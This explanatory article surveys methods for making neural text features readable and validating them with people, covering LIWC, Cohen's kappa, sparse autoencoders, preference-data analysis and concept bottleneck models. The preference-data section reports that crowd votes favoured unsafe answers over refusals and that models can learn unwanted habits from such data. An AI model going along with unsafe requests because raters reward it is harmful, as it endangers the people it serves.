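# Generating explainable neural features for text analysis and validating them with human participants

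## What a text feature is and what it takes to explain one

A text feature is a measurable property of a text. It may be a yes/no value, such as whether a headline addresses a question to the reader, or a number, such as the percentage of a speech's words that are pronouns. Researchers use features to relate texts to outcomes such as clicks on a news story, the party of a speaker, or the star rating of a restaurant. Many of the numbers researchers now compute from text come from neural networks. These numbers predict outcomes well, but few of them correspond to anything a reader could identify in the text. Work on explainable neural features tries to derive from them properties that people can understand and apply, then tests with human participants whether they can.

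One text analysis task is to predict which of two headlines for the same article will get more clicks. The American publisher Upworthy ran thousands of such comparisons between 2013 and 2015, assigning visitors to versions at random, and Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) released the records in *The Upworthy Research Archive*. A version's click rate is its clicks divided by the number of visitors assigned to it. Wording can matter a great deal. *When curiosity gaps backfire* (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, 2025) describes an early success with a video first captioned "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family". The company changed the caption to "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got", and the video drew 17 million views. Most people could suggest a reason, such as that the second caption holds back the ending or omits a name that few readers know.

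A neural model offers no such reason. It first turns each headline into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the whole text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, worked on the Upworthy headlines with embeddings of 1,536 numbers. A simple predictor subtracts headline B's list from headline A's, multiplies each difference by a weight fitted to past pairs, and adds up the results:

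score = w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + w₁₅₃₆(a₁₅₃₆ − b₁₅₃₆)

If the score is above zero, the predictor picks headline A. An analyst can print every weight, but the complete account of one prediction would read "number 212 was higher by 0.03, number 213 was lower by 0.01" and so on for 1,536 entries. Nobody knows what number 212 measures, so an editor cannot use that account to write the next headline. Replacing the embedding with something more readable also makes the predictions worse. On these headlines, the first step of the replacement lowered Movva and colleagues' AUC by 0.08, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

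Text embeddings can be built so that each entry has a plain meaning. Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) do this with yes/no questions in *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*. If the questions are whether a text is about health, whether it is about politics and whether it describes research, the sentence "A study shows that exercise is good for health" becomes [1, 0, 1]. The most detailed version of their embedding has 13,914 questions, which may still be too many to read. Oda and colleagues therefore also measure how many questions a person would have to go through to interpret a result.

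### Features, neurons and descriptions

Each entry of an embedding is a feature, though usually an unreadable one. A neuron, a single unit of a neural network, is also a feature. It takes in numbers, computes a weighted sum of them and outputs one number. A feature's activation is its value on a given text. The target variable is the outcome the analyst wants to explain, here which headline won, and its labels are its classes ("A won", "B won"). A feature's description is a sentence that states in ordinary language what the feature picks out, such as "asks the reader a question".

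A feature's description may not match the texts on which the feature is active. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reserve the term "interpretable feature" for one whose values correspond to the presence or absence of a single concept. One feature of headlines that they list is described as "Protests or actions of dissent". It is active on "Sometimes Silence Is The Best Form Of Protest", as expected, but also on "This May Be the Most Important Battle Of Our Times", which a person given only the description might well say does not fit. Fidelity is how closely the texts that fit a description match the texts on which the feature is active.

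The neurons of a language model are hard to describe. As Peng and colleagues explain, they tend to encode many concepts at once, so no short sentence covers everything that activates them. Even a neuron that seems to encode one simple concept may not. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues examined such neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, and found that the apparent concept changed with the collection of texts they looked at.

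### Explaining the texts or explaining the model

*Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes explaining a dataset from explaining a model, and adds that similar techniques can serve both. An editor who wants to know why some headlines outperform others is trying to explain a dataset. She can use a model to find a rule and then discard the model. An engineer who wants to know why a click predictor keeps favouring one sort of headline is trying to explain the model, and the headlines are his test material. Much of the literature switches between the two aims without saying so.

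The difference matters when a description is slightly wrong. Suppose a neuron is active on every headline with a question mark, and its description reads "asks the reader a question". The neuron is also active on headlines that quote somebody else's question, which the description doesn't cover. This matters little to the editor. She can have people mark new headlines by the description and see whether the marked ones get fewer clicks. If they do, she has learned something about headlines, whatever the neuron was doing. Movva and colleagues explicitly take this view, since they ultimately care about how well the description predicts the target variable and treat fidelity to the neuron as a means to that. For the engineer, the description is false because his model reacts to punctuation, and if he trusts the description he will look for the fault in the wrong place.

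### Word lists and topic models

Readable features are much older than embeddings. The best-known set comes from Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program developed by the psychologist James Pennebaker and his colleagues. LIWC compares each word of a text with a dictionary and reports the percentage of words in each category, such as pronouns, negative emotion or social processes, so anyone can check the result by hand. The 2015 dictionary has 6,548 words in 85 categories. In the caption about the baby, one of the eleven words is "they", so the caption would score about 9 percent in a category for third-person plural pronouns. The caption about Zach Wahls would score zero in that category.

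The method's weakness is that it counts each word without its context, so "bright" counts the same in "a bright lamp" and "a bright student". Researchers still use LIWC, often alongside an embedding. For example, *FACET* (2026), a study that estimates personality traits from people's life stories, combines 65 LIWC columns with a neural representation of the transcript.

It is doubtful that the word counts improve the prediction in such a pairing. Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, using five collections of recordings, in English and Chinese, from people with and without signs of depression. They compared real LIWC scores with three substitutes: a mathematical mixture of the categories, scores from other participants, and random values with the same spread in each category. If the named categories carried information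 that the neural representations lacked, the real scores should have consistently predicted better. None of the eight planned comparisons, which also included leaving LIWC out, showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The largest collection had only 275 participants, so a modest benefit could have gone undetected. Yeh and colleagues still value LIWC as a layer of interpretation that others can audit, but they warn that a feature's readable name is not evidence that a model uses the psychological quality the name suggests.

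Topic models do not need a hand-made dictionary. The classic version, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats each text as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of probabilities over words, and it searches for the topics that best account for which words occur together. A text's share of a given topic is then a feature. The analyst sees each topic as a list of its most probable words, and someone still has to decide what words like "water, river, dam, drought" have in common. Jonathan Chang and colleagues showed in 2009 that people do not always see a connection, by asking them to spot a word that did not belong.

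Counts of short phrases also leave interpretation to the reader. An earlier study of speeches in the US Congress found that the phrase "oil companies" was characteristic of Democratic speakers. Movva and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell from the phrase alone whether those speakers were praising the companies or attacking them. The corresponding description from their own method makes the speaker's stance clear: "criticizes oil companies or oil industry practices".

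*SenteCon* (2023) connects word lists to neural models by keeping LIWC's categories but replacing word counts with embedding similarity. It averages the embeddings of all the words in a category to find the category's centre, then scores a new sentence on each category by how close the sentence's embedding is to that centre. A sentence can therefore score high on a category without containing any of its words, and "bright" can count more towards light or intelligence depending on the words around it.

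To test whether the scores from *SenteCon* still matched the meanings of their category names, the researchers had six people rate each of 100 lines of dialogue from the television series *Friends* on each of 52 categories, for a total of 31,200 ratings. When the language model was used without further training, the scores followed the human ratings much more closely than LIWC's word counts did. The researchers then trained the model further on dialogue from the same series. Accuracy at predicting the sentiment of a line rose from 57.6 to 68.1 percent, compared with 49.5 percent for plain LIWC, but agreement with the human ratings fell below that of LIWC's counts. The accuracy figures alone did not show that the scores had lost much of the meaning their category names described.

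### How social scientists check a coding rule

Social scientists faced this problem long before neural networks, because they too name properties of texts, such as "aggressive language". Wang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement*, summarise the usual safeguard and apply it to machine-made features. The researcher writes a codebook that defines the property precisely enough for a stranger to apply it. Two or more coders independently mark the same texts, and the researcher reports how often they agreed, corrected for chance.

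Writing the rule down exposes its gaps. A codebook entry for "asks the reader a question" has to specify whether rhetorical and quoted questions count, and whether "This is What They Got" counts, since it contains a question word but isn't a question. Coders need to work separately because, if they talk, they can reach agreement that the written rule alone would not have produced.

The correction for chance needs some arithmetic. The most common version is Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960:

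κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of texts on which the coders agreed, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by luck if each kept the same overall rate of yes answers but gave them out at random. Suppose two coders mark 25 headlines:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Coder A: no | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| Total | 10 | 15 | 25 |

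Coders A and B both say yes to 8 headlines and both say no to 12, so they agree on 20 of 25 and pₒ = 20/25 = 0.80. Coder A says yes 44 percent of the time and coder B 40 percent, so by chance both would say yes to 0.44 × 0.40 = 0.176 of the headlines and no to 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.336, which gives a chance agreement pₑ of 0.512. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) = 0.288 / 0.488, or 0.59. This means the coders achieved 59 percent of the agreement possible beyond chance.

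For rare features, raw agreement can rise while kappa falls. Suppose both coders say yes to one headline, both say no to 22, and they split on the remaining two, one each way. Raw agreement rises to 0.92. But two coders who each say no to 23 of 25 headlines would agree on about 85 percent of them by chance, so kappa falls to 0.46. Most features that neural methods produce are this rare, so raw agreement overstates how reliably people can code them.

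Wang and colleagues reject any feature with a kappa below 0.70, a threshold taken from a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. The two coders in the table, with a kappa of 0.59, would fall short. Wang and colleagues also show that if both coders make mistakes at the same rate, equally often in either direction and independently of each other, that rate is at most (1 − √κ)/2. A kappa of 0.70 then limits each coder to about 8 percent wrong answers, and 0.59 to about 12 percent. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, since coders who misunderstand a definition in the same way agree on their mistakes, which raises kappa. A single answer can also change kappa considerably when the sample is small. In their human tests, Wang and colleagues had raters apply each definition to 25 texts. At that size, if coder B changed one of the three disputed "no" answers in the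 table to "yes", kappa would rise from 0.59 to 0.68.

Two coders can also reach a high kappa with a description that does not match what the neuron detects. They might apply "asks the reader a question" identically while the neuron responds to question marks. This problem does not arise with a traditional codebook, because the researcher starts with a rule that defines the feature. A neural feature starts as a column of numbers with no rule, so researchers first have to find a feature, often one that predicts the target variable. They then write a description of it, or have a language model write one, from texts on which the feature is active. They check the description by using it to predict activations on other texts. Finally, they test whether people can apply the description and whether it is useful to them.

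## Learning features with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents an embedding as a few active features out of many. It learns the features from the texts, so nobody has to list them beforehand. HypotheSAEs, a method by Movva and colleagues, trains an SAE on the embeddings of a collection of texts, selects the features that best predict the target variable, and has a language model describe each one. Training does not use the target variable, so the same SAE could be used to study clicks, shares or any other outcome of those texts.

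### The encoder and the decoder

HypotheSAEs starts from an embedding e of 1,536 numbers. The SAE has M features, of which at most k may be active on any one text. An encoder computes the activations z, and a decoder uses them to rebuild the embedding as ê:

z = ReLU(TopK(W(e − b) + c))

ê = Vz + b

The vector b starts out as the centre of the training embeddings, so e − b measures how a text differs from a typical one. The matrix W holds 1,536 weights for each feature. Multiplying W by e − b and adding the offsets in c gives each feature a score. TopK keeps the k highest scores and sets the others to zero, then ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. Each feature's direction is a column of 1,536 numbers in V. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to b.

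Suppose an SAE has M = 5 and k = 2, and the five scores for a headline are 2.1, 0.3, −0.5, 1.4 and 0.9. Only the first and fourth features stay active, so z = (2.1, 0, 0, 1.4, 0) and the rebuilt embedding is b + 2.1v₁ + 1.4v₄, where v₁ and v₄ are the two directions. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the reconstruction loss, which is the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one:

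L = ‖e − ê‖²

A feature that never ranks among the top k has no effect on this loss, so training would never improve it. Movva and colleagues add a second, smaller loss that trains "dead" features, those inactive for 256 steps, to reconstruct the error left by the active ones.

### Why sparsity tends to give readable features

The limit of four active features per text encourages readable features, even though the loss does not measure readability. If all M features could be active at once, countless sets of directions would rebuild the embedding equally well, and most would be mixtures as unreadable as the original 1,536 numbers. When only four can be active, each has to account for a large part of what distinguishes the text. Each also has to be reusable across texts, because the total number of features is limited. Properties such as "asks a question" or "is about a video" meet both requirements,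 since each headline has only a few of the many properties headlines can have.

This intuition is unproven, but some evidence supports it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared an SAE with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which embeddings vary most and gives every text a value on all of them. Each method produced 32 features on each of seven datasets. A language model described each feature, and a second one applied the description to new texts. The second model's answers correlated significantly with the activations for an average of 19.6 of the 32 SAE features, but only 4.9 of the principal components. A weak correlation can still be significant, however. The average correlation for SAE features was 0.33, so many descriptions captured only part of what activated the feature.

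M and k determine how specific the features are. In an example from Movva and colleagues, an SAE trained on restaurant reviews with M = 16 and k = 4 might have a single feature for mentions of price. With M = 32, that feature might split into one for high prices and one for low prices. Raising k to 8 as well would let the SAE also capture minor properties, such as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values also produce more features that duplicate each other or have no clear meaning.

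A large SAE can lose general features as it gains specific ones. For example, it may have a feature for cheap cocktails during happy hour but none for prices in general. One remedy is to train SAEs of different sizes and pool their features.

### Selecting the features that predict the target variable

The second step cuts the features down to a number that people can read, 20 in the tests on real data. Movva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the target variable y from the activations Z, with a penalty on the size of the coefficients β. For a numerical target such as a star rating, and with N texts, the regression minimises

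(1/N)‖y − Zβ‖² + λ(|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_M|)

The second term, an L1 penalty, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. When all variables have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and the features are uncorrelated, a feature with a positive correlation r to the target receives the coefficient r − λ/2, or zero if r is smaller than λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a correlation of 0.15 gives a coefficient of 0.05, and a correlation of 0.08 gives zero. Raising λ removes more features, so Movva and colleagues search for the value that leaves exactly 20. If two features are nearly identical, the penalty tends to keep only one, because the other adds little to the prediction. For a yes/no target, they replace the squared error with the logistic regression loss.

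### The headline experiment

Movva and colleagues paired the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates in each Upworthy test, which makes the contrast sharper than pairing two arbitrary versions would. This gave about 8,800 pairs for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 4,400 held out for the final test. Upworthy sometimes reused a headline in several tests, so the researchers made sure no headline appeared in both the training and the held-out pairs.

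They trained two SAEs on the individual headlines, one with M = 256 and k = 8 and one with M = 32 and k = 4, and pooled the 288 features. For each pair, they subtracted headline B's activations from headline A's. Features equally active on both headlines cancel out, which removes much of the subject matter the two versions share. They then used the L1 regression to select the 20 features whose differences best predicted the winner.

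The final test used the descriptions alone. A language model marked the held-out headlines for each of the 20 descriptions, and a single regression related all the marks to the winner. To allow for 20 tests, Movva and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025. Fifteen descriptions passed, including these:

| Description (shortened) | Separation score |
|---|---|
| mentions photography or images | +0.26 |
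| mentions situations that evoke discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 |
| refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 |
| focuses on a female subject and her personal journey | +0.14 |
| asks a question directly to the reader | −0.12 |
| mentions environmental issues | −0.15 |
| mentions actions that benefit a community | −0.16 |

The separation score is the average of the target variable where the feature is present minus its average where the feature is absent. A score of −0.12 means that headlines with a question for the reader have a win rate 12 percentage points lower than headlines without one. These headlines may also differ in other ways, so the score alone does not show that the question reduces clicks.

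Each feature predicts little by itself. The photography feature has the highest separation score, but its AUC is only 0.51, barely above guessing, presumably because few headlines mention photographs. All 20 features together reach an AUC of 0.69. Some of the findings are more specific than earlier ones. Studies using word lists had found that negative words raise click rates and positive words lower them, while these features identify particular kinds of negative content, such as embarrassment and offensive behaviour. Movva and colleagues also tested five hypotheses that Batista and Ross had obtained from a language model in 2024 for the same headlines. Those five had an AUC of 0.59 alone and 0.70 with the 15 new features, all of which remained significant.

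### Comparison with other methods

Movva and colleagues ran the same test on Yelp restaurant reviews, with the star rating as the target variable, and on US Congress speeches from 2005–07, with the speaker's party as the target. They compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. BERTopic groups texts with similar embeddings into topics. NLParam trains a small network to predict the target and has a language model describe its neurons. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their labels and asks it for hypotheses. Each method proposed 20 features per dataset. The table gives the number of features that were significant on held-out texts. The figures in brackets show how well all 20 predicted the target, measured by AUC for headlines and speeches and by R² (the share of variance explained) for reviews.

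| Method | Headlines | Yelp | Congress | Significant, of 60 | Time and cost on Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 (0.69) | 15 (0.76) | 15 (0.70) | 45 | 18 minutes, $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 (0.66) | 11 (0.58) | 8 (0.65) | 24 | 15 hours, $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 (0.62) | 12 (0.65) | 10 (0.64) | 23 | 3 minutes, $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 (0.65) | 12 (0.78) | 5 (0.68) | 20 | 10 hours, $11.02 |

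Each method's cost depends on how often it calls a language model. NLParam and HypoGeniC use a language model to check every candidate feature against every training text. HypotheSAEs gets the activations of all its features from one pass through the SAE and calls a language model only for the few features it selects. At January 2025 prices, running either NLParam or HypoGeniC on all 200,000 Yelp reviews would have cost more than $500 and taken 78 hours, compared with about $1 and 20 minutes for HypotheSAEs. Movva and colleagues therefore limited the two slower methods to 20,000 training texts, which put them at a disadvantage on Yelp and Congress. The headline collection was small enough for every method to use in full, and the gap was widest there.

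HypoGeniC did slightly better on Yelp, with an R² about 0.02 higher. Movva and colleagues attribute this to label leakage, where features nearly restate the star rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". Such a feature predicts well but doesn't help a restaurant owner learn what went wrong. HypotheSAEs found more specific complaints, including food poisoning and dishonest business practices, but it also produced a feature with the same fault. That feature, "mentions dissatisfaction or criticism of service, staff, or management", explains 61 percent of the variance in ratings by itself, close to the 67 percent for HypoGeniC's feature about disappointment. At least three of the 15 significant features describe rude staff in slightly different words. The count of significant features is meant to reward variety, but on 10,000 held-out reviews, near duplicates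 can each pass the significance test.

In the congressional speeches, some features reflect procedure rather than opinion. The strongest sign of a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a separation score of 0.30. Republicans controlled both chambers at the time, and the majority party manages the schedule. Other features reflect opinion, such as criticism of tax breaks for the wealthy, which marked Democrats with a score of 0.44. Movva and colleagues also asked for 100 features instead of 20. Of the 100, 33 were significant, and 28 of those remained significant after accounting for the 300 most partisan phrases from an earlier study.

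Real datasets have no known correct answers, so Movva and colleagues also ran tests in which they knew what the method should find. They marked a Wikipedia article as positive if it belonged to any of five categories, withheld the categories from the method, and checked whether the features recovered them. One feature, "is about episodes of The Simpsons television show", matched its category almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is a perfect match). Another was too narrow because it picked out only New York State routes, while the category covered roads across the north-eastern United States. They also ran a harder version with 15 categories and a similar test on the topics of congressional bills. Across the three tests, with three measures each, HypotheSAEs scored highest in eight of the nine comparisons. BERTopic, which was designed for finding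 topics, scored highest in the other and was usually the closest competitor.

### What preference data rewards

Developers train chatbots partly on preference data, in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In the preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to identify which qualities people favor in these comparisons. For headlines, the SAE processed each text separately before the subtraction. The adapted method, WIMHF, instead trains the SAE on the difference between the embeddings of the two answers, so its features describe how answers differ.

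This requires a change to the encoder. A standard SAE sets negative activations to zero, so it would need separate features for "answer A is more formal" and "answer B is more formal". WIMHF removes the ReLU so that activations can be negative, and their sign shows which answer has more of the property. An SAE with only 32 features, about four of them active on each pair, was enough for all seven datasets. In one dataset, Movva, Milli and colleagues found that using 128 features yielded 72 that were distinct and well described, instead of 24. But averaged over all seven datasets, larger SAEs had more redundancy and predicted people's choices no better.

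The features show which preferences a dataset can measure, since annotators can only express a preference about something that varies between the answers they see. Participants in two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages with a contentious topic. Community Alignment used a single model, prompted to give four answers reflecting diverse values, and its answers differ in content, such as whether they mention social justice.

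WIMHF finds what annotators reward by relating each feature to their choices, holding the difference in length between answers constant. On LMArena, a public site where users compare chatbots, an answer that refuses the request is 31 percentage points less likely to win, and Movva, Milli and colleagues confirmed that the winning answer was often unsafe. In HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic collected to make chatbots helpful and harmless, answers that go along with violent or illegal requests are 14 points less likely to win. Jokes make an answer more likely to win on Reddit and LMArena, but less likely in the other datasets compared. Developers often mix such datasets for training, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the model unpredictably.

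Some features need interpretation before anyone acts on them. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasise sustainability are 34 points less likely to win. Three quarters of its annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the result. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid the subject when it is relevant.

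Developers can also use the features to find individual examples to correct. Movva, Milli and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs on which the refusal feature was strongest. They then trained a reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them. Its accuracy rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent on a safety test where guessing gives 25 percent, with no significant loss on other skills.

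The 32 readable features predict choices less well than a reward model that offers no explanation, with an average AUC of 0.67 against 0.77. Inverse Constitutional AI, which asks a language model to propose principles directly, is a fairer comparison because its output is also readable. Across five datasets, 43 of WIMHF's 50 leading features were significant, compared with 28 of 50 for Inverse Constitutional AI.

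### Features from inside a language model

Training an SAE takes thousands of texts, which many studies do not have. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, instead use an SAE already trained on the internal states of a large language model, Llama 3.3 70B. The model processes a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each token the SAE gives activations for 65,536 features. For each feature, they keep the highest activation anywhere in the text. The result is an "SAE embedding", a list of 65,536 numbers, one for each feature. Most of the features already have a description.

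To compare two collections of texts, they measure the share of texts in each collection that activate a given feature, then subtract one share from the other. Using this method on answers from ten chatbots, they found that Grok-4 clarifies ambiguities in the question 20 percentage points more often than the others. Having a language model find such differences directly cost two to eight times as much, partly because the model has to process the texts again for every comparison.

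SAE embeddings can also capture how a text is written, whereas ordinary embeddings mostly reflect its subject. When Jiang and colleagues searched for texts matching "model stuck in repetitive loop", an ordinary embedding returned a text about repetitive loops, while the SAE embedding returned one that kept repeating "de la peur et de la peur et". They also looked for features that tend to occur together in the training data of the chatbot Tulu 3, and found that answers to mathematical prompts often contained "I hope it is correct". The trained chatbot had picked up the phrase and sometimes used it in answers to programming questions.

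A ready-made SAE reflects its training texts. This one was trained on chat logs, and the searches worked best on similar material. The descriptions that came with it were also unreliable, so Jiang and colleagues rewrote the most important ones before comparing models.

With tens of thousands of features and a small dataset, many features will appear related to the target by chance. Testing 10,000 irrelevant features at the usual 5 percent level would produce about 500 false findings. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) presents a procedure for limiting false findings, intended for economists, whose surveys and experiments may have only a few hundred written answers. The analyst decides how many false findings would be too many, and the procedure keeps the probability of reaching that number below a set level. It estimates how the features vary together, which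 makes it less strict than dividing the threshold by 10,000. Carlson presents it as a complement to HypotheSAEs, for collections too small to train an SAE.

### Three years of posts about ChatGPT

In *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the method to study how people's concerns about ChatGPT had changed since its launch, a question with no target variable in the usual sense. They trained an SAE with 128 features, four active per post, on 137,154 Reddit posts from December 2022 to November 2025. They then discarded 42 features that were generic, rare or about subjects outside their focus, such as image generation. A language model marked every post for the remaining 86, and the researchers tracked how often each feature appeared over time. To see whether trends shifted with new products, they fitted lines whose slope could change only at the dates of twelve major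 model releases.

Most of the changes suggest that ChatGPT became an ordinary product. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use it fell from 61 to 26 percent, while the share complaining that it did not work as expected rose from 17 to 32 percent. Posts about mental health support and emotional attachment to ChatGPT began to increase soon after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Dai and colleagues show that a monitor running at the time could have detected the increase by October 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue.

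These figures count what people thought worth posting, which is different from how they use the product. In OpenAI's own usage data, only 1.9 percent of messages were about companionship or social and emotional matters. The timing also does not prove that GPT-4o caused the change, but a steady rise that begins shortly after a release is a good reason to look further.

### Different seeds, different features

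An SAE starts training from random weights, which are set by a number called the seed. Two SAEs that differ only in their seed can learn different features from the same data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on the internal states of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30 percent of the features were shared across seeds. SAEs with the TopK rule, which HypotheSAEs also uses, depended more on the seed than an older type that limits activity with a penalty. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features should be treated as one useful way to divide up what a model represents, rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

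This is a bigger problem for an engineer explaining a model than for an editor studying headlines. The 15 headline features passed a test on held-out pairs, and that result holds regardless of what another seed would have produced. But another seed might have produced a different 15, so a feature's absence from the list is not evidence that it is unrelated to clicks.

Instability may also be milder in small SAEs trained on embeddings of whole texts. Movva, Milli and colleagues trained WIMHF twice on HH-RLHF with different seeds and found a close counterpart for most features. For example, "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice" in one run corresponded to "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information" in the other. However, they compared the wording of the descriptions, and features with similar descriptions can be active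 on different texts.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined which features fail to reappear when an SAE is retrained. They trained 96 SAEs of 16,384 features each on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their decoder directions was at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. They defined a feature's stability as the share of the other 95 SAEs that contained a match. Average stability was about 0.75, but few features were near that value. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none.

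Unstable features matter less than stable ones. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for stable features, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction less. Their descriptions more often concern spelling or punctuation, and 39 percent contain the word "substring", compared with 11 percent for stable features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that each run's unstable features collectively cover much the same region of the embedding space. Any two non-parallel directions in a plane can be combined to describe every point on it, so two SAEs may learn the same plane but different directions within it. An unstable feature can therefore reflect something real even if there are other reasonable ways to divide it up.

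To reduce this instability, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed duplicates and used the ones that reappeared most often as the starting point for a new SAE. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed the model's internal states almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead ties each feature's encoder weights to its decoder direction during training, which leaves fewer ways for two runs to differ. The apparent benefit of such methods depends on the measure of stability. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports one figure for features whose decoder directions match across seeds and a stricter one that also requires the encoder weights to match.

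In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the encoder, which computes all the activations in a single step and often misses the ones that would rebuild the input best. Training then adjusts the decoder's directions to fit these poor activations. Their method, ConSDL, drops the encoder and searches for the best activations for each input separately, with a penalty that keeps most of them at zero. Because the penalty also makes the active ones too small, ConSDL then recalculates them without it. It also discourages features that are active together from having similar directions.

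On artificial data with known features, ConSDL recovered almost all of them, even where standard SAEs failed. On two language models and two image models, the average similarity of matched directions across seeds was 0.84, which is 17.6 percent higher than the average of six kinds of SAE but only 1.9 percent higher than the best of them. Agreement between activations improved by 13.3 percent over the best competitor. Training is slower because the method searches for activations one input at a time, and Choi and colleagues have tried it only on small models.

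## Having a language model propose the features

Researchers can have a language model propose a description of a feature, such as "asks the reader a question", and then measure the feature by checking the description against every text. This reverses the order used with a sparse autoencoder, which finds a feature first and leaves a language model to describe what it picks out. Zhong's *Augmenting Statistical Models with Natural Language* presents the approach as ordinary regression with less manual work. An analyst who wants to know what distinguishes two sets of items has to think of properties that might matter, mark which items have each property, and fit a regression to the marks. Traditional statistical models help only with the last step, while a language model can also do the first two.

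The description defines the feature, as in a traditional codebook, so there is no separate column of numbers that it could describe inaccurately. But a proposed description may be so vague that two readers mark different texts, or so close to the target variable that it explains nothing. Marking also takes a lot of computation, since a language model must answer 200,000 questions to apply 20 descriptions to 10,000 texts.

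### Concept bottleneck models

Most of these methods borrow a design from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), which graded knee x-rays and identified birds. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have specified, such as "bone spurs", and then predicts the target variable from those concepts alone. "Concept" is this literature's word for a feature with a description. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) divides the model into concept detectors g and a front-end model h:

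ŷ = h(g₁(x), g₂(x), …, g_m(x))

Each detector estimates the probability that the input x has a particular concept. The front-end model makes its prediction from those m values alone, so they fully account for what it predicts. People can also correct the values. If a radiologist notices that a detector has missed a bone spur, she can change that value and see whether the predicted grade changes.

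The original design needs experts to write the concepts and annotate the training data. *Language in a Bottle* (2022) instead used GPT-3 to write the concepts for image classification, as factual sentences about each category. A second model scored how well each sentence matched an image. With one training image per category, the resulting classifier was 11.7 percent more accurate than a linear classifier without named concepts, but with more images their accuracy was comparable.

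### Text Bottleneck Models

*Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to text. In its Text Bottleneck Models (TBM), GPT-4 proposes the concepts and measures them. Each concept is like a short codebook entry. The entry for "build quality" in product reviews contains a definition, a question about what the review says about build quality, four possible answers and a guide to choosing between them. "Positive" counts as +1, "negative" as −1, and "uncertain" and "not applicable" as 0.

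TBM starts with no concepts and runs for 30 rounds. In each round it collects training texts for which the current model predicts the wrong rating, preferably texts that the existing concepts don't distinguish. Suppose the concepts so far are "food quality" and "atmosphere". One review praises both but complains about the short menu, and gives three stars. Another praises everything, including the choice of dishes, and gives five. Both reviews score (+1, +1), so the model must predict the same rating for both, and the best single prediction is four. TBM shows GPT-4 such reviews with their ratings, and GPT-4 proposes a new concept, "menu variety". The first review scores −1 on it and the second +1, so a weight of 1 moves the predictions to three and five stars.

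GPT-4 then tidies the new concept's wording and scores texts on it, and TBM refits the linear model. TBM keeps the concept only if it improves predictions on a random sample of 100 training texts by at least a set amount. The finished model has at most 30 concepts. Its weights show how much each concept matters overall, and a text's scores show how the model reached its prediction for that text. GPT-4 also quotes the passage it based each score on.

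Ludan and colleagues tested TBM on 12 datasets, each with about 250 training texts and 250 test texts. On three sentiment classification tasks, TBM's average accuracy was 0.896, close to that of a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 (0.900) and higher than that of GPT-4 shown ten examples (0.840). On six tasks outside sentiment, TBM averaged 0.745 and the fine-tuned model 0.823. The gap was widest for fake news, where TBM scored 0.755 and the fine-tuned model 0.950. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into independent parts, while the truth of a claim may depend on when someone made it, which a sum of separate scores cannot capture.

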